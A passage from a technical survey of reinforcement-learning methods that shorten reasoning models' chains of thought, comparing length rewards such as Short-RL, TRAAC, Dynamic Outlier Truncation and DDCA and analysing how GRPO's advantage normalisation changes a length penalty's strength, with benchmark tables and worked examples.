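| D | correct | 266 | 0.967 | 0.84 |
| E | correct | 3,266 | 0.593 | 0 |
| F | wrong | – | 0 | −1.34 |

Training neither encourages nor discourages E, and it gives B no advantage over C. If every response in a group is correct, the weight is zero and the group has no effect on training. The method therefore does not act directly on problems the model always solves, where much of the repetition occurs.

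The bell curves fit the lengths only roughly. With 64 responses per question on OlympiadBench, the lengths of correct responses passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of normality on 74.3% of questions and the Shapiro–Wilk test on 27.7%. In training, the estimate uses eight responses. When the correct lengths are more spread out than the lengths overall, the formula has no peak, and *SmartThinker* uses the shortest response in the group as its target, even if that response is wrong. The limit on the penalty weight makes this much less harmful than it would be under ShorterBetter.

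On the three benchmarks used to retest ShorterBetter, *SmartThinker* gave higher average accuracy than the original models:

| Model | Original accuracy | SmartThinker accuracy | Original tokens | SmartThinker tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 60.7 | 61.9 | 9,980 | 5,169 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73.1 | 74.5 | 8,463 | 5,382 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 13,040 | 7,747 |

The 7B model's gain comes from AIME 2025, where its score rose from 35.0% to 40.8% with only four responses per problem. At the two sizes both methods cover, the released ShorterBetter models scored 9.6 and 6.2 points lower than *SmartThinker*, but their responses were 55% and 35% shorter.

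An ablation on the 1.5B model changed the target and the penalty weight separately. Using the shortest response in the group as the target lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 58.2%, with 4,242 tokens. Keeping the estimated target but fixing the weight at 0.001 lowered it to 57.5%, with 3,644 tokens. The two changes had similar effects on accuracy, and both also shortened the responses. Because no runs with the two targets had the same final length, the experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy difference comes from the better estimate and how much from compressing less.

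## Short-RL: limiting which answers are penalised, and when

The Kimi Team delayed its length reward because an early penalty could slow training. When Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, applied the same reward from the first step, the models stopped reasoning and answered nearly everything wrong. Their remedy, Short-RL, keeps the min–max scale but penalises only correct answers that exceed a tolerated length, and only while the model's accuracy is near its best so far.

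### Collapse when the penalty starts at the first step

Yuan and colleagues added the Kimi reward to four existing training projects. Logic-RL teaches Qwen2.5-7B to solve logic puzzles involving two to eight people. The other three teach mathematics: DeepScaleR starts from the 1.5B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, while Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Reason start from Qwen2.5-7B. With a penalty weight of 1, all four runs collapsed:

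| Project | Accuracy, no length reward | Accuracy, Kimi reward | Final tokens, no length reward | Final tokens, Kimi reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | 79 | 9 | 2,632 | 33 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2 | 0.0 | 3,072 | 9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0 | 0.0 | 840 | 8 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2 | 0.1 | 791 | 9 |

On Logic-RL they also tried weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and responses still shrank rapidly to very short outputs.

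Short wrong answers never earned more than correct ones, so that cannot explain the collapse. In the mathematics projects, a correct answer earned 3 points, a wrong answer in the proper format −0.5, and a badly formatted response −3. The length term could add or subtract at most 0.5, so every correct answer scored at least 2.5 points more than every wrong one.

Comparisons among wrong answers are a more likely cause. When a group has no correct response, the Kimi reward still favours shorter answers, and Yi and colleagues found that rewarding the shortest answer in such groups was enough to ruin training. The problem can also compound, because as responses shorten, the model solves fewer problems, so more groups contain no correct answer and length determines more of the updates.

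Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the reward suppresses exploration, because it penalises long wrong attempts more than short ones and, among correct responses, always rewards the shortest most. They found that the variety of the model's responses in meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure fell gradually under the Kimi reward at a weight of 0.1. But very short responses have less room for variety, so the decline may be partly a result of the shortening and not its cause.

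The other explanation is that penalising length interferes with learning the task, since a model may need long attempts to find a method that works. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) supports this with a more direct test, in which the same length penalty produced an accurate, fast model when training began from a late pretraining checkpoint but failed when it began from an earlier one. The earlier model had not yet learned to produce correct responses of medium length, so there were no good shorter responses to reward.

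### The three conditions

The final version of the Short-RL paper, *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), defines the length reward as follows:

- wrong answer: 0
- correct answer no longer than the shortest correct response plus a tolerance: 0.5
- longer correct answer: 0.5 − (length − shortest correct length) / (longest correct length − shortest correct length)

Short-RL sets every length reward to 0 when the current batch's accuracy is more than a set amount below the highest batch accuracy so far. Yuan and colleagues usually set that amount to 5 percentage points and used a penalty weight of 1 throughout.

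The rewards below are for the running example with a tolerance of 200 tokens. Each advantage is the reward minus the group mean. The advantages are calculated twice, first with correct and incorrect answers scoring 1 and 0, as in earlier sections, and then with them scoring 3 and −0.5, as in the mathematics projects.

| Response | Tokens | Answer | Length reward | Advantage (1 and 0) | Advantage (3 and −0.5) |
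|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.73 | −2.4 |
| B | 2,000 | correct | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| D | 4,000 | correct | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| E | 7,000 | correct | −0.5 | −0.23 | 0.6 |
| F | 9,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.73 | −2.4 |

Short-RL penalises E more than the Kimi reward, which gave it −0.25, because E is now the longest response in the comparison set. If correctness were scored 1 or 0, training would discourage E even though its answer is right. The larger correctness reward in the mathematics projects prevents this, because it makes a length-reward weight of 1 only as strong as a weight of 0.29 on the 1 and 0 scale.

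Once all the correct responses to a prompt are within 200 tokens of the shortest, the tolerance gives them the same reward, so the pressure for brevity stops. The Kimi reward and Arora and Zanette's have no such stopping point. However, the reward drops abruptly at the edge of the tolerance. If the shortest correct response has 2,000 tokens and the longest has 2,200, both earn 0.5. One more token on the longest would lower its reward to −0.5.

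The accuracy condition can allow the penalty from the first batch, which is by definition the best so far, although Yuan and colleagues say it activates the penalty only after learning is stable. The penalty can also stay on while accuracy rises steadily, because the condition detects only drops from the best batch. Some of those drops are chance. A Logic-RL batch has 64 responses, so if the model's true accuracy is 80%, batch accuracy has a standard deviation of about 5 points from random variation. A batch that scores high by chance also raises the accuracy that all later batches are compared with. In practice, the condition often switched the penalty off early in training, as intended, but noise may account for some of that.

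### Accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues compared Short-RL with ordinary training and three other length rewards. "Kimi (post)" adds the Kimi reward in a second stage, after ordinary training. "Efficient" is Arora and Zanette's reward, with weights between 0.02 and 0.10. ThinkPrune penalises correct responses beyond a fixed token limit. On Logic-RL the results were:

| Method | Logic puzzles | AMC | AIME | Average tokens during training | Final tokens |
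|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi (post) | 82 | 39.9 | 8.1 | 1,477 | 763 |
| Efficient | 68 | 37.4 | 7.8 | 772 | 843 |
| ThinkPrune | 76 | 38.5 | 7.4 | 832 | 793 |
| Short-RL | 93 | 42.2 | 8.7 | 889 | 535 |

Short-RL improved accuracy on the puzzles by 14 points and cut the final length by 80%. Accuracy rose by 10 points on three-person puzzles, 11 on four-person puzzles, and 14 to 17 on the other sizes. Training allowed at most 4,096 tokens per response, and the standard model averaged 2,632, which suggests that some of its attempts were cut off. Short-RL may therefore have gained partly by finishing within the limit, as ShorterBetter probably did on AIME.

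In mathematics, where accuracy is the average over five benchmarks, Short-RL mostly preserved accuracy instead of improving it:

| Project | Method | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Final tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Standard | 47.2 | 2,523 | 3,072 |
| DeepScaleR | Kimi (post) | 46.8 | 2,523 | 1,678 |
| DeepScaleR | Efficient | 35.5 | 1,517 | 1,537 |
| DeepScaleR | ThinkPrune | 45.8 | 1,589 | 1,621 |
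| DeepScaleR | Short-RL | 48.0 | 1,692 | 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Standard | 43.0 | 746 | 840 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Kimi (post) | 43.3 | 746 | 621 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Efficient | 37.8 | 578 | 655 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | ThinkPrune | 40.6 | 677 | 682 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Short-RL | 42.9 | 660 | 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | Standard | 42.2 | 703 | 791 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | Kimi (post) | 42.8 | 703 | 601 |
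| SimpleRL-Reason | Efficient | 32.2 | 492 | 532 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | ThinkPrune | 39.1 | 613 | 598 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | Short-RL | 43.9 | 554 | 620 |

Short-RL's small gains over standard training on DeepScaleR and SimpleRL-Reason come mostly from AIME 2024, where it solved one and two more of the 30 problems, respectively.

Efficient did far worse in the DeepScaleR project than in Arora and Zanette's own tests. At a weight of 0.10, it scored 57.8% on MATH500, while their 1.5B model scored 81.9%. Arora and Zanette trained for only 100 steps, and Yuan and colleagues suspected that longer training would expose more harm. But the mathematics projects also used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards, and that division had sharply lowered accuracy in Arora and Zanette's test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the loss comes from longer training.

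### Saving tokens in training and in use

Kimi (post) is a stronger competitor than the other two. In all three mathematics projects, its final responses were slightly shorter than Short-RL's, and its accuracy was within about a point. The main difference is the number of tokens generated during training. Kimi (post) applies its penalty only after ordinary training, so its average response length during that training is the same as with no length reward (1,477 or 2,523 tokens). Those figures exclude the second stage, which adds more tokens. Short-RL shortens responses during the main training run, so the model generates less text in each later step.

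The saving in training matters less the more people use the finished model. Each Logic-RL step generates 64 responses, so saving 588 tokens per response comes to about 38 million tokens over 1,000 steps. The final Short-RL model uses 2,097 fewer tokens per response than the standard one, so it would save the same amount again in about 18,000 responses. The saving in training is therefore minor for a popular model, but it matters for an experimental model that answers few questions, because training takes most of the computation.

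### Which conditions prevent the collapse

Yuan and colleagues (2025) added the conditions one at a time on Logic-RL and tracked accuracy on five-person puzzles. Restricting the penalty to correct answers avoided the worst of the collapse. Adding the tolerance preserved the variety of responses, but they described accuracy as still unstable, so they introduced the accuracy condition. All three together gave the highest accuracy. The results are shown only as curves, without a table of scores, so it is hard to judge how much each condition contributed.

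None of these runs uses the accuracy condition without the correctness gate. Kimi (post) offers partial evidence about that case, because it penalises long wrong answers as well as long correct ones and didn't collapse. Starting the penalty late can therefore be enough on its own to prevent collapse, at least for a model that already solves many of its training problems.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, examined the correctness gate more closely. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, giving correct answers a bonus for brevity with a weight of 0.3, and varied the weight of a separate length penalty on wrong answers:

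| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.8 | 5,553 |
| wrong answers, weight 0 (first run) | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| wrong answers, weight 0 (second run) | 59.6 | 591 |
| wrong answers, weight 0.01 | 65.8 | 901 |
| wrong answers, weight 0.05 | 61.8 | 991 |
| wrong answers, weight 0.10 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

Even a tiny penalty on wrong answers led to collapse. One of the two runs with the gate also collapsed. The other seemed fine on MATH500, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 30.0% before training to 10.0%.

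Lee and colleagues' printed formula for wrong answers penalises short ones more than long ones, the reverse of what their text describes. If their code followed the formula, the three runs with a penalty on wrong answers don't test the explanation in their text. This doubt doesn't apply to another of their runs, which subtracted a penalty that grew with length from every response, right or wrong, and ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

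When all the responses in a group are wrong, the danger is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps the push towards brevity from fading, even when the lengths barely differ. The Short-RL paper argues that the division makes the advantages grow without limit when the lengths are similar, but its own calculation for two responses gives advantages of exactly 1 and −1, however small the difference in length.

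A third group, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025), also found that limiting the length reward to correct answers matters. In *Think Right*, they trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and up to 2 for a short one. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the model scored 71.3% on AMC problems with 3,900 tokens. When wrong answers could earn it too, it scored 34.9% with 700 tokens.

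### How much tolerance, and when to ease off

In the Logic-RL project, Yuan and colleagues varied one tolerance at a time:

- For the length tolerance they tried 0, 100, 200 and 300 tokens. At 0, responses were shortest and accuracy fell. The other three values gave similar accuracy, with responses growing moderately longer as the tolerance rose.
- For the permitted drop in accuracy they tried 0, 5, 10 and 100 points. Larger values keep the penalty on more of the time, and at 100 it never switches off. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, with the best results at about 5 points.

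Accuracy was more sensitive to the second setting. The suitable length tolerance also depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues used 100 tokens for DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero and 50 for SimpleRL-Reason. A fixed tolerance of 200 tokens is more than a third of the length of the final Logic-RL response but would hardly matter in a 10,000-token chain of thought.

A gradual adjustment can replace the on-off condition. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) lowers the penalty weight when accuracy drops below a reference value, and recommends settings that let the weight reach zero within about ten steps. The reference value must be a good guess at the achievable accuracy. With a reference of 0.7, which was too high, the weight soon fell to zero and stayed there, so responses remained long. Short-RL avoids this guess by taking its reference from the model's own best batch.

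Lee and colleagues instead track recent changes in accuracy. Their method, ACOER, raises the weight in steps of 2% and cuts it by 5% when average accuracy falls by 2 points or more. It also measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers. The model reached 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens and 36.7% on AIME 2025, much better than either run with a constant weight. But on the hardest MATH500 problems (level 5), accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

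*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) goes further and rewards longer reasoning at first, then switches to a penalty once accuracy converges. It argues that accuracy rises with length up to some point and then levels off, so added length helps the model find correct answers at first but is mostly waste later. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting length too quickly hurts accuracy and that overly easy training problems make the chain of thought collapse faster. Even a correctness gate gives little protection on easy problems, because they have many short correct answers.

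### *Think Right*: a floor under the min–max score

Singh and colleagues soften the penalty by changing the shape of the reward. Their method, TRAAC, gives a correct response the higher of two scores:

- min–max score: (longest length − length) / (longest length − shortest length)
- median score: 1 / (1 + exp((length − median length) / (0.1 × median length)))

The median score is 0.5 at the median, close to 1 well below it and close to 0 well above it. It acts as a floor under the min–max score. Suppose lengths range from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens with a median of 8,000:

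| Tokens | Min–max score | Median score | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 7,000 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A response of 5,000 tokens now earns almost as much as one of 2,000, so the model has little reason to shorten its responses below a moderate length. The floor has this effect mainly when most responses are long. With the lengths from the running example, where the median is 3,500, the floor would raise B from 0.88 to 0.99 and leave D and E unchanged, which would slightly increase the pressure on long responses. Qwen3-4B averaged 7,000 to 9,200 tokens on AMC and AIME problems under a limit of 10,000, so its lengths were closer to those in the table.

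TRAAC doesn't compare lengths within one prompt's group. It sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by the share of correct responses, then compares each response with those to problems of similar difficulty over the last ten steps. It also deletes the reasoning steps that the model pays least attention to when it finishes thinking, and trains on a mixture of original and shortened responses. An ablation changed only the length reward:

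| Length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 27.6 | 9,200 | 68.2 | 7,000 |
| min–max score only | 25.3 | 6,600 | 64.1 | 4,200 |
| with the floor | 45.5 | 6,700 | 79.5 | 4,200 |

The two trained models used about the same number of tokens, so this is unusually good evidence that the shape of a length reward matters apart from how much it shortens responses. But the scores are averages over repeated tests, not separate training runs, and a flatter version of the curve reached only 31.9% on AIME. The experiment needs repeating because changing the shape made such a large difference.

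Part of the gain over the untrained model comes from the 10,000-token limit, which lowered that model's score. With a limit of 15,000 tokens in both training and testing, the untrained model scored 47.7% on AIME and TRAAC scored 51.9%. The softened length reward can also lower accuracy on its own. Across four benchmarks, training for correctness alone gave 46.5% accuracy with 6,100 tokens. Adding the length reward without sorting by difficulty or deleting steps gave 44.5% with 2,800 tokens, and the full method gave 48.2% with 4,800.

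### Dynamic Outlier Truncation: cutting only the extreme responses

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, noticed that responses to easy problems grew longer during training even when the model already answered them correctly every time. When all the answers in a group are correct, each has an advantage of zero, so the growth must have come from training on other problems. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, which suggests that habits useful on hard problems had spread to easy ones.

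Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, therefore acts only on groups in which every answer is correct. It sets a cutoff at the group's mean length plus three standard deviations and truncates any response that exceeds that cutoff by at least 32 tokens. The scoring program then checks the truncated text, which usually no longer contains an answer and so loses its reward.

Suppose 31 correct responses have 2,000 tokens each and one has 6,000. The cutoff, three standard deviations above the mean, is 4,213 tokens, so the long response loses its answer and scores 0. GRPO then gives it an advantage of −5.57 and each of the others 0.18. GRPO magnifies a lone failure among successes, which is partly why such a rare intervention can have a large effect. The method needs large groups because no response can exceed the cutoff in a group of ten or fewer. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each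 prompt; with the eight that Short-RL uses, the cutoff would never apply.

They trained the three DeepSeek-R1 distillations with a limit of 8,000 tokens and Qwen3-4B with 32,000:

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 30.0 → 52.2 | 15,498 → 5,151 | 84.0 → 89.9 | 5,483 → 1,423 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 55.1 → 62.6 | 13,088 → 4,903 | 92.2 → 94.3 | 4,026 → 1,293 |
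| R1-Distill-32B | 72.4 → 73.2 | 10,299 → 4,151 | 94.3 → 95.0 | 3,557 → 1,369 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.4 → 74.1 | 14,407 → 11,487 | 94.4 → 95.0 | 5,197 → 2,203 |

Most of the shortening came from parts of the training recipe other than truncating outliers. Those parts alone brought the 1.5B model's AIME responses down to 6,879 tokens, 83% of the total reduction, with 51.5% accuracy. The 8,000-token limit probably explains much of that reduction. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* warns that models trained with a short limit may come to prefer shorter outputs whatever the length reward. The Qwen3-4B result is more informative because its limit was loose. Its responses shortened by 58% on MATH500 and 20% on AIME, as one would expect from a method that intervenes only on problems the model reliably solves.

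Truncation shortened the 1.5B model's AIME responses by a further 25% without lowering accuracy, although it affected fewer than 0.5% of responses in training. Its restrictions were necessary, because also applying it to groups with wrong answers lowered AIME accuracy to 47.8%, and cutoffs of one or two standard deviations made training collapse.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training models to judge computer code, describes a less extreme way to penalise long responses. The method subtracts 0.6 from a successful response that is longer than three quarters of the group's best-scoring responses, but only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. In the running example, only E would lose reward, falling from 1 to 0.4. When the developers instead applied a penalty continuously, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the model investigated for 7 turns rather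 than 10, and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

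## How advantage normalisation changes the strength of a length reward

A developer sets the strength of a length reward with the penalty weight, but advantage normalisation can cancel that weight. GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so their standard deviation is proportional to the weight and the division removes it. Arora and Zanette pointed this out and omitted the division from their method. Later methods drop the affected groups, divide by a different quantity, or calculate the signals for correctness and length separately.

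### Why the weight cancels

Suppose every response to a prompt is correct and earns 1 − α × f, where f is a length score and α is the penalty weight. Then:

- reward minus the group mean: −α × (f − mean of f)
- standard deviation of the rewards: α × (standard deviation of f)
- GRPO advantage: −(f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f)

The weight multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it disappears. Arora and Zanette work out one case. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response earns 1, so its advantage is

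(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

Without the division, its advantage would be α/2, which is 0.1 at a weight of 0.2 and 0.025 at a weight of 0.05. The division multiplies the advantage by 17 at the larger weight and by 69 at the smaller one, so a cautious developer who picks a small weight gets the most magnification.

The even spread matters only for the figure of √3. The weight cancels for any set of lengths, as the four correct responses in the running example show when they form a group by themselves:

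| Response | Tokens | RLOO, α = 0.05 | RLOO, α = 0.2 | GRPO, any α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 1.08 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.55 |
| D | 4,000 | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.05 |
| E | 7,000 | −0.023 | −0.092 | −1.59 |

Adding the two wrong answers, A and F, makes the weight matter again, because the difference between right and wrong answers then accounts for most of the standard deviation. In the full group of six, the GRPO advantages of B and E differ by 0.27 at a weight of 0.2 and by 0.06 at a weight of 0.05. In the all-correct group, they differ by 2.67 at either weight.

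The division also removes the scale of the lengths. Under a plain penalty per token, correct responses of 2,000, 2,010, 2,020 and 2,050 tokens get the same GRPO advantages as B, C, D and E. No advantage in a group of k responses can exceed √(k − 1), or 2.65 for a group of eight, but trivial differences in length can still produce advantages as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones.

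Groups in which every response is correct are common. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets every response right in 43% of groups of eight. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and all 16 earned the reward on nearly 40% of prompts in the middle and later phases of training.

The weight cancels in the same way when every answer is wrong and the reward penalises the length of wrong answers. In Lee and colleagues' runs with such a penalty, collapse began at step 600 with a weight of 0.01, at step 800 with 0.05 and at step 1,000 with 0.10. Making the penalty ten times smaller did not prevent or delay collapse, as the cancellation would predict. The evidence is weak, though, because each weight had only one run, the formula as printed rewards longer wrong answers instead of penalising them, and a run with no penalty on wrong answers also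 collapsed from step 600.

### Training with and without the division

Arora and Zanette tested the division and found that response length fell rapidly while training accuracy dropped sharply. They published this result as curves, without final scores. They attribute the drop in accuracy to length falling faster than the model could absorb. They suspected the same problem in their run at a weight of 0.4, which had no division but also shortened responses very quickly.

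They therefore used RLOO, which has no such division. All-correct groups still favour short responses, but only in proportion to the weight.

The ablation shows that the division did harm, but it doesn't prove that all-correct groups were responsible, because dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much mixed groups count relative to one another. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general effect as amplifying groups whose rewards vary little. It notes that Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

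### Leaving out groups that differ only in length

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for a more selective penalty. Its method, Anchor-based Process Reward, finds the sentence in which the model first states its final answer and penalises only the reasoning after it. A correct response earns 1 − β × (tokens of reasoning after that sentence), and a wrong one earns 0. If all the answers to a prompt are correct, normalisation cancels β, so the developer can no longer use it to balance accuracy against length.

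To avoid this, they use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups containing both right and wrong answers. It discards the other groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. In the remaining groups, correctness mostly determines the standard deviation of the rewards. When seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.33 before any length penalty, so a difference of 0.1 between the rewards of two correct responses becomes a difference of about 0.3 in their advantages. Doubling β roughly doubles that difference.

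The model therefore has no direct incentive to be brief on problems it always solves, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. On MATH500, the 1.5B model's responses became 51% shorter, while its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7%. The brevity it learned on mixed groups apparently carried over to easier problems, although the training also penalised responses that came close to its limit of 8,192 tokens.

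The experiments give little support to the argument for the filter. Chang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with ordinary GRPO at two values of the penalty weight β, 0.0002 and 0.0005. The smaller value gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length, so β still had an effect, presumably through the mixed groups. GRPO also needed 600 steps to make responses as short as DAPO did in 50. If all-correct groups had made the length penalty too strong, GRPO should have shortened responses faster.

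The step counts make DAPO look somewhat faster than it is, because it samples prompts in batches of 384 to fill an update of 128. The two setups also differed in several other settings, and no run changes only the filter. The paper attributes DAPO's speed to its penalty on overlong responses.

### Dividing by a different spread

A developer can keep the division but use the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues subtract each group's mean reward as usual, then divide every advantage by that batch-wide standard deviation. Groups where every answer is correct no longer get their own small divisor, so the penalty weight keeps its effect.

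The 7B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a reward of 0 for any response over the length limit. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When advantages were divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher than under GRPO at a similar length. This doesn't test the √3 problem, because rewards were only 0 or 1, so a group whose responses were all correct and within the limit had no differences to magnify. GRPO's division probably hurt accuracy through groups with one or two successes, where it makes the advantages very large.

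*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same team, divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before multiplying by the weights and adding the results. It then normalises across the batch. Applied to a relative length reward, this would give length the same strength in mixed and all-correct groups, and the weight would still have an effect because it is applied after the division. However, trivial differences in length would still be magnified.

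Their mathematics experiments used a fixed target instead, with a length reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results for the 7B model on AIME 2024 were:

| Length reward | Algorithm | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
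| correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalisation (GDPO) raised accuracy over GRPO by 2.9 points without the correctness gate and by 4.4 points with it. The gate added 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO. Lowering the weight of the ungated reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong responses, probably because even a weak incentive was enough to meet such an easy target.

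Liu and colleagues also report a case in which removing the division failed. They trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for a correct call and another from 0 to 1 for the required format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76.3% of the time, GDPO 80.7%, and GRPO without the division 0%. Because the format reward had the smaller range, the division may have helped by magnifying it in groups where correctness hardly varied. This magnification is useful when the model must learn the behaviour that the small reward encourages, but it makes a length penalty too strong when the developer kept the penalty small on purpose.

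### Whether wrong answers dilute the length baseline

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify a problem that arises even without the division. Suppose a correct response earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. Let p be the share of correct responses and M their mean length. The group's mean reward is then p × (1 − γM), and the advantage of a correct response is

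(1 − p) − γ × (length − p × M)

The formula compares the response's length with p × M instead of M. In the running example, the correct responses average 4,000 tokens and two thirds of the responses are correct, so the baseline drops to 2,667 tokens. Response C, at 3,000 tokens, counts as long even though it is shorter than the average correct response. Peng and colleagues call this the "dilution of length baseline" and argue that it penalises correct responses too heavily.

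Rearranging the same formula shows what dilution does and doesn't change:

(1 − p) × (1 − γM) − γ × (length − M)

The second part compares each response with the true mean of the correct responses. The first part is the same for all of them. Dilution therefore lowers every correct response's advantage by an equal amount and leaves their order, and the gaps between them, as they were. At a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, subtracting the group mean gives:

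| Response | Answer | Diluted advantage | Advantage using the correct mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | −0.40 | −0.67 |
| B | correct | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| C | correct | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| D | correct | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| E | correct | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| F | wrong | −0.40 | −0.67 |

C still has a clearly positive advantage, even though it counts as long. B leads E by 0.50 in both columns, but dilution weakens the overall push towards right answers and away from wrong ones by 40% here, because the average correct response earns only 0.6. Dilution also makes E's advantage negative, so training now discourages E.

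Dilution is therefore a problem mainly because it weakens the correctness signal. It happens because the length term only subtracts from the reward. If short correct responses gained as much in total as long ones lost, the length term would average zero among the correct responses, and the two columns would be identical.

### Separate advantages for accuracy and length

Peng and colleagues remove the dilution with Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), which calculates two advantages for each response:

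total advantage = accuracy advantage − β × length advantage

The accuracy advantage is the ordinary RLOO advantage for rewards of 1 and 0. The length advantage starts from Arora and Zanette's score, σ(z). It subtracts the mean score of the other correct responses and multiplies the result by the share of the group that is correct. Wrong answers get a length advantage of 0. With β at 0.2, the running example gives:

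| Response | Accuracy advantage | Length advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.208 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.107 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.305 | 0.34 |
| F (wrong) | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

A positive length advantage means the response is longer than its correct peers, so it lowers the total. The wrong answers get the full −0.80, compared with −0.72 under Arora and Zanette's reward at the same weight.

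A long correct response can still have a negative total advantage. With seven of eight answers correct, the total for a response two standard deviations above the mean length turns negative at a weight of about 0.36, compared with 0.28 under Arora and Zanette's reward. If all eight are correct, every accuracy advantage is 0 and the longer responses always have a negative total. DDCA thus applies its strongest length pressure to the groups that Chang and colleagues discard. This is safer than in GRPO because DDCA never divides by the standard deviation of rewards, so β limits the pressure.

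Multiplying by the share of correct responses is meant to protect hard problems, but the length pressure falls by less than that share does. This is because leaving a response out of a small comparison set exaggerates its distance from the others. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the length pressure is 44% of its level in an all-correct group, rather than 25%.

Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5B models on 2,470 past competition problems, with eight responses to each prompt. They compared DDCA with RLOO rewarding correctness alone and with GRPO using a linear length penalty. The averages cover GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025:

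| Model | Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | none | 81.2 | 1,683 | 21.9 | 12,158 | 65.0 | 6,612 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | RLOO | 85.1 | 1,921 | 25.0 | 11,202 | 68.1 | 6,061 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | GRPO, linear penalty | 76.1 | 421 | 23.3 | 10,160 | 64.6 | 4,747 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DDCA | 85.0 | 1,211 | 26.5 | 9,616 | 68.5 | 4,908 |
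| DeepScaleR-1.5B | none | 86.9 | 1,700 | 31.1 | 8,301 | 72.5 | 4,522 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLOO | 87.2 | 1,424 | 30.8 | 7,994 | 72.5 | 4,182 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, linear penalty | 77.2 | 224 | 27.5 | 6,437 | 68.3 | 2,981 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DDCA | 86.9 | 672 | 29.8 | 6,109 | 72.2 | 3,095 |

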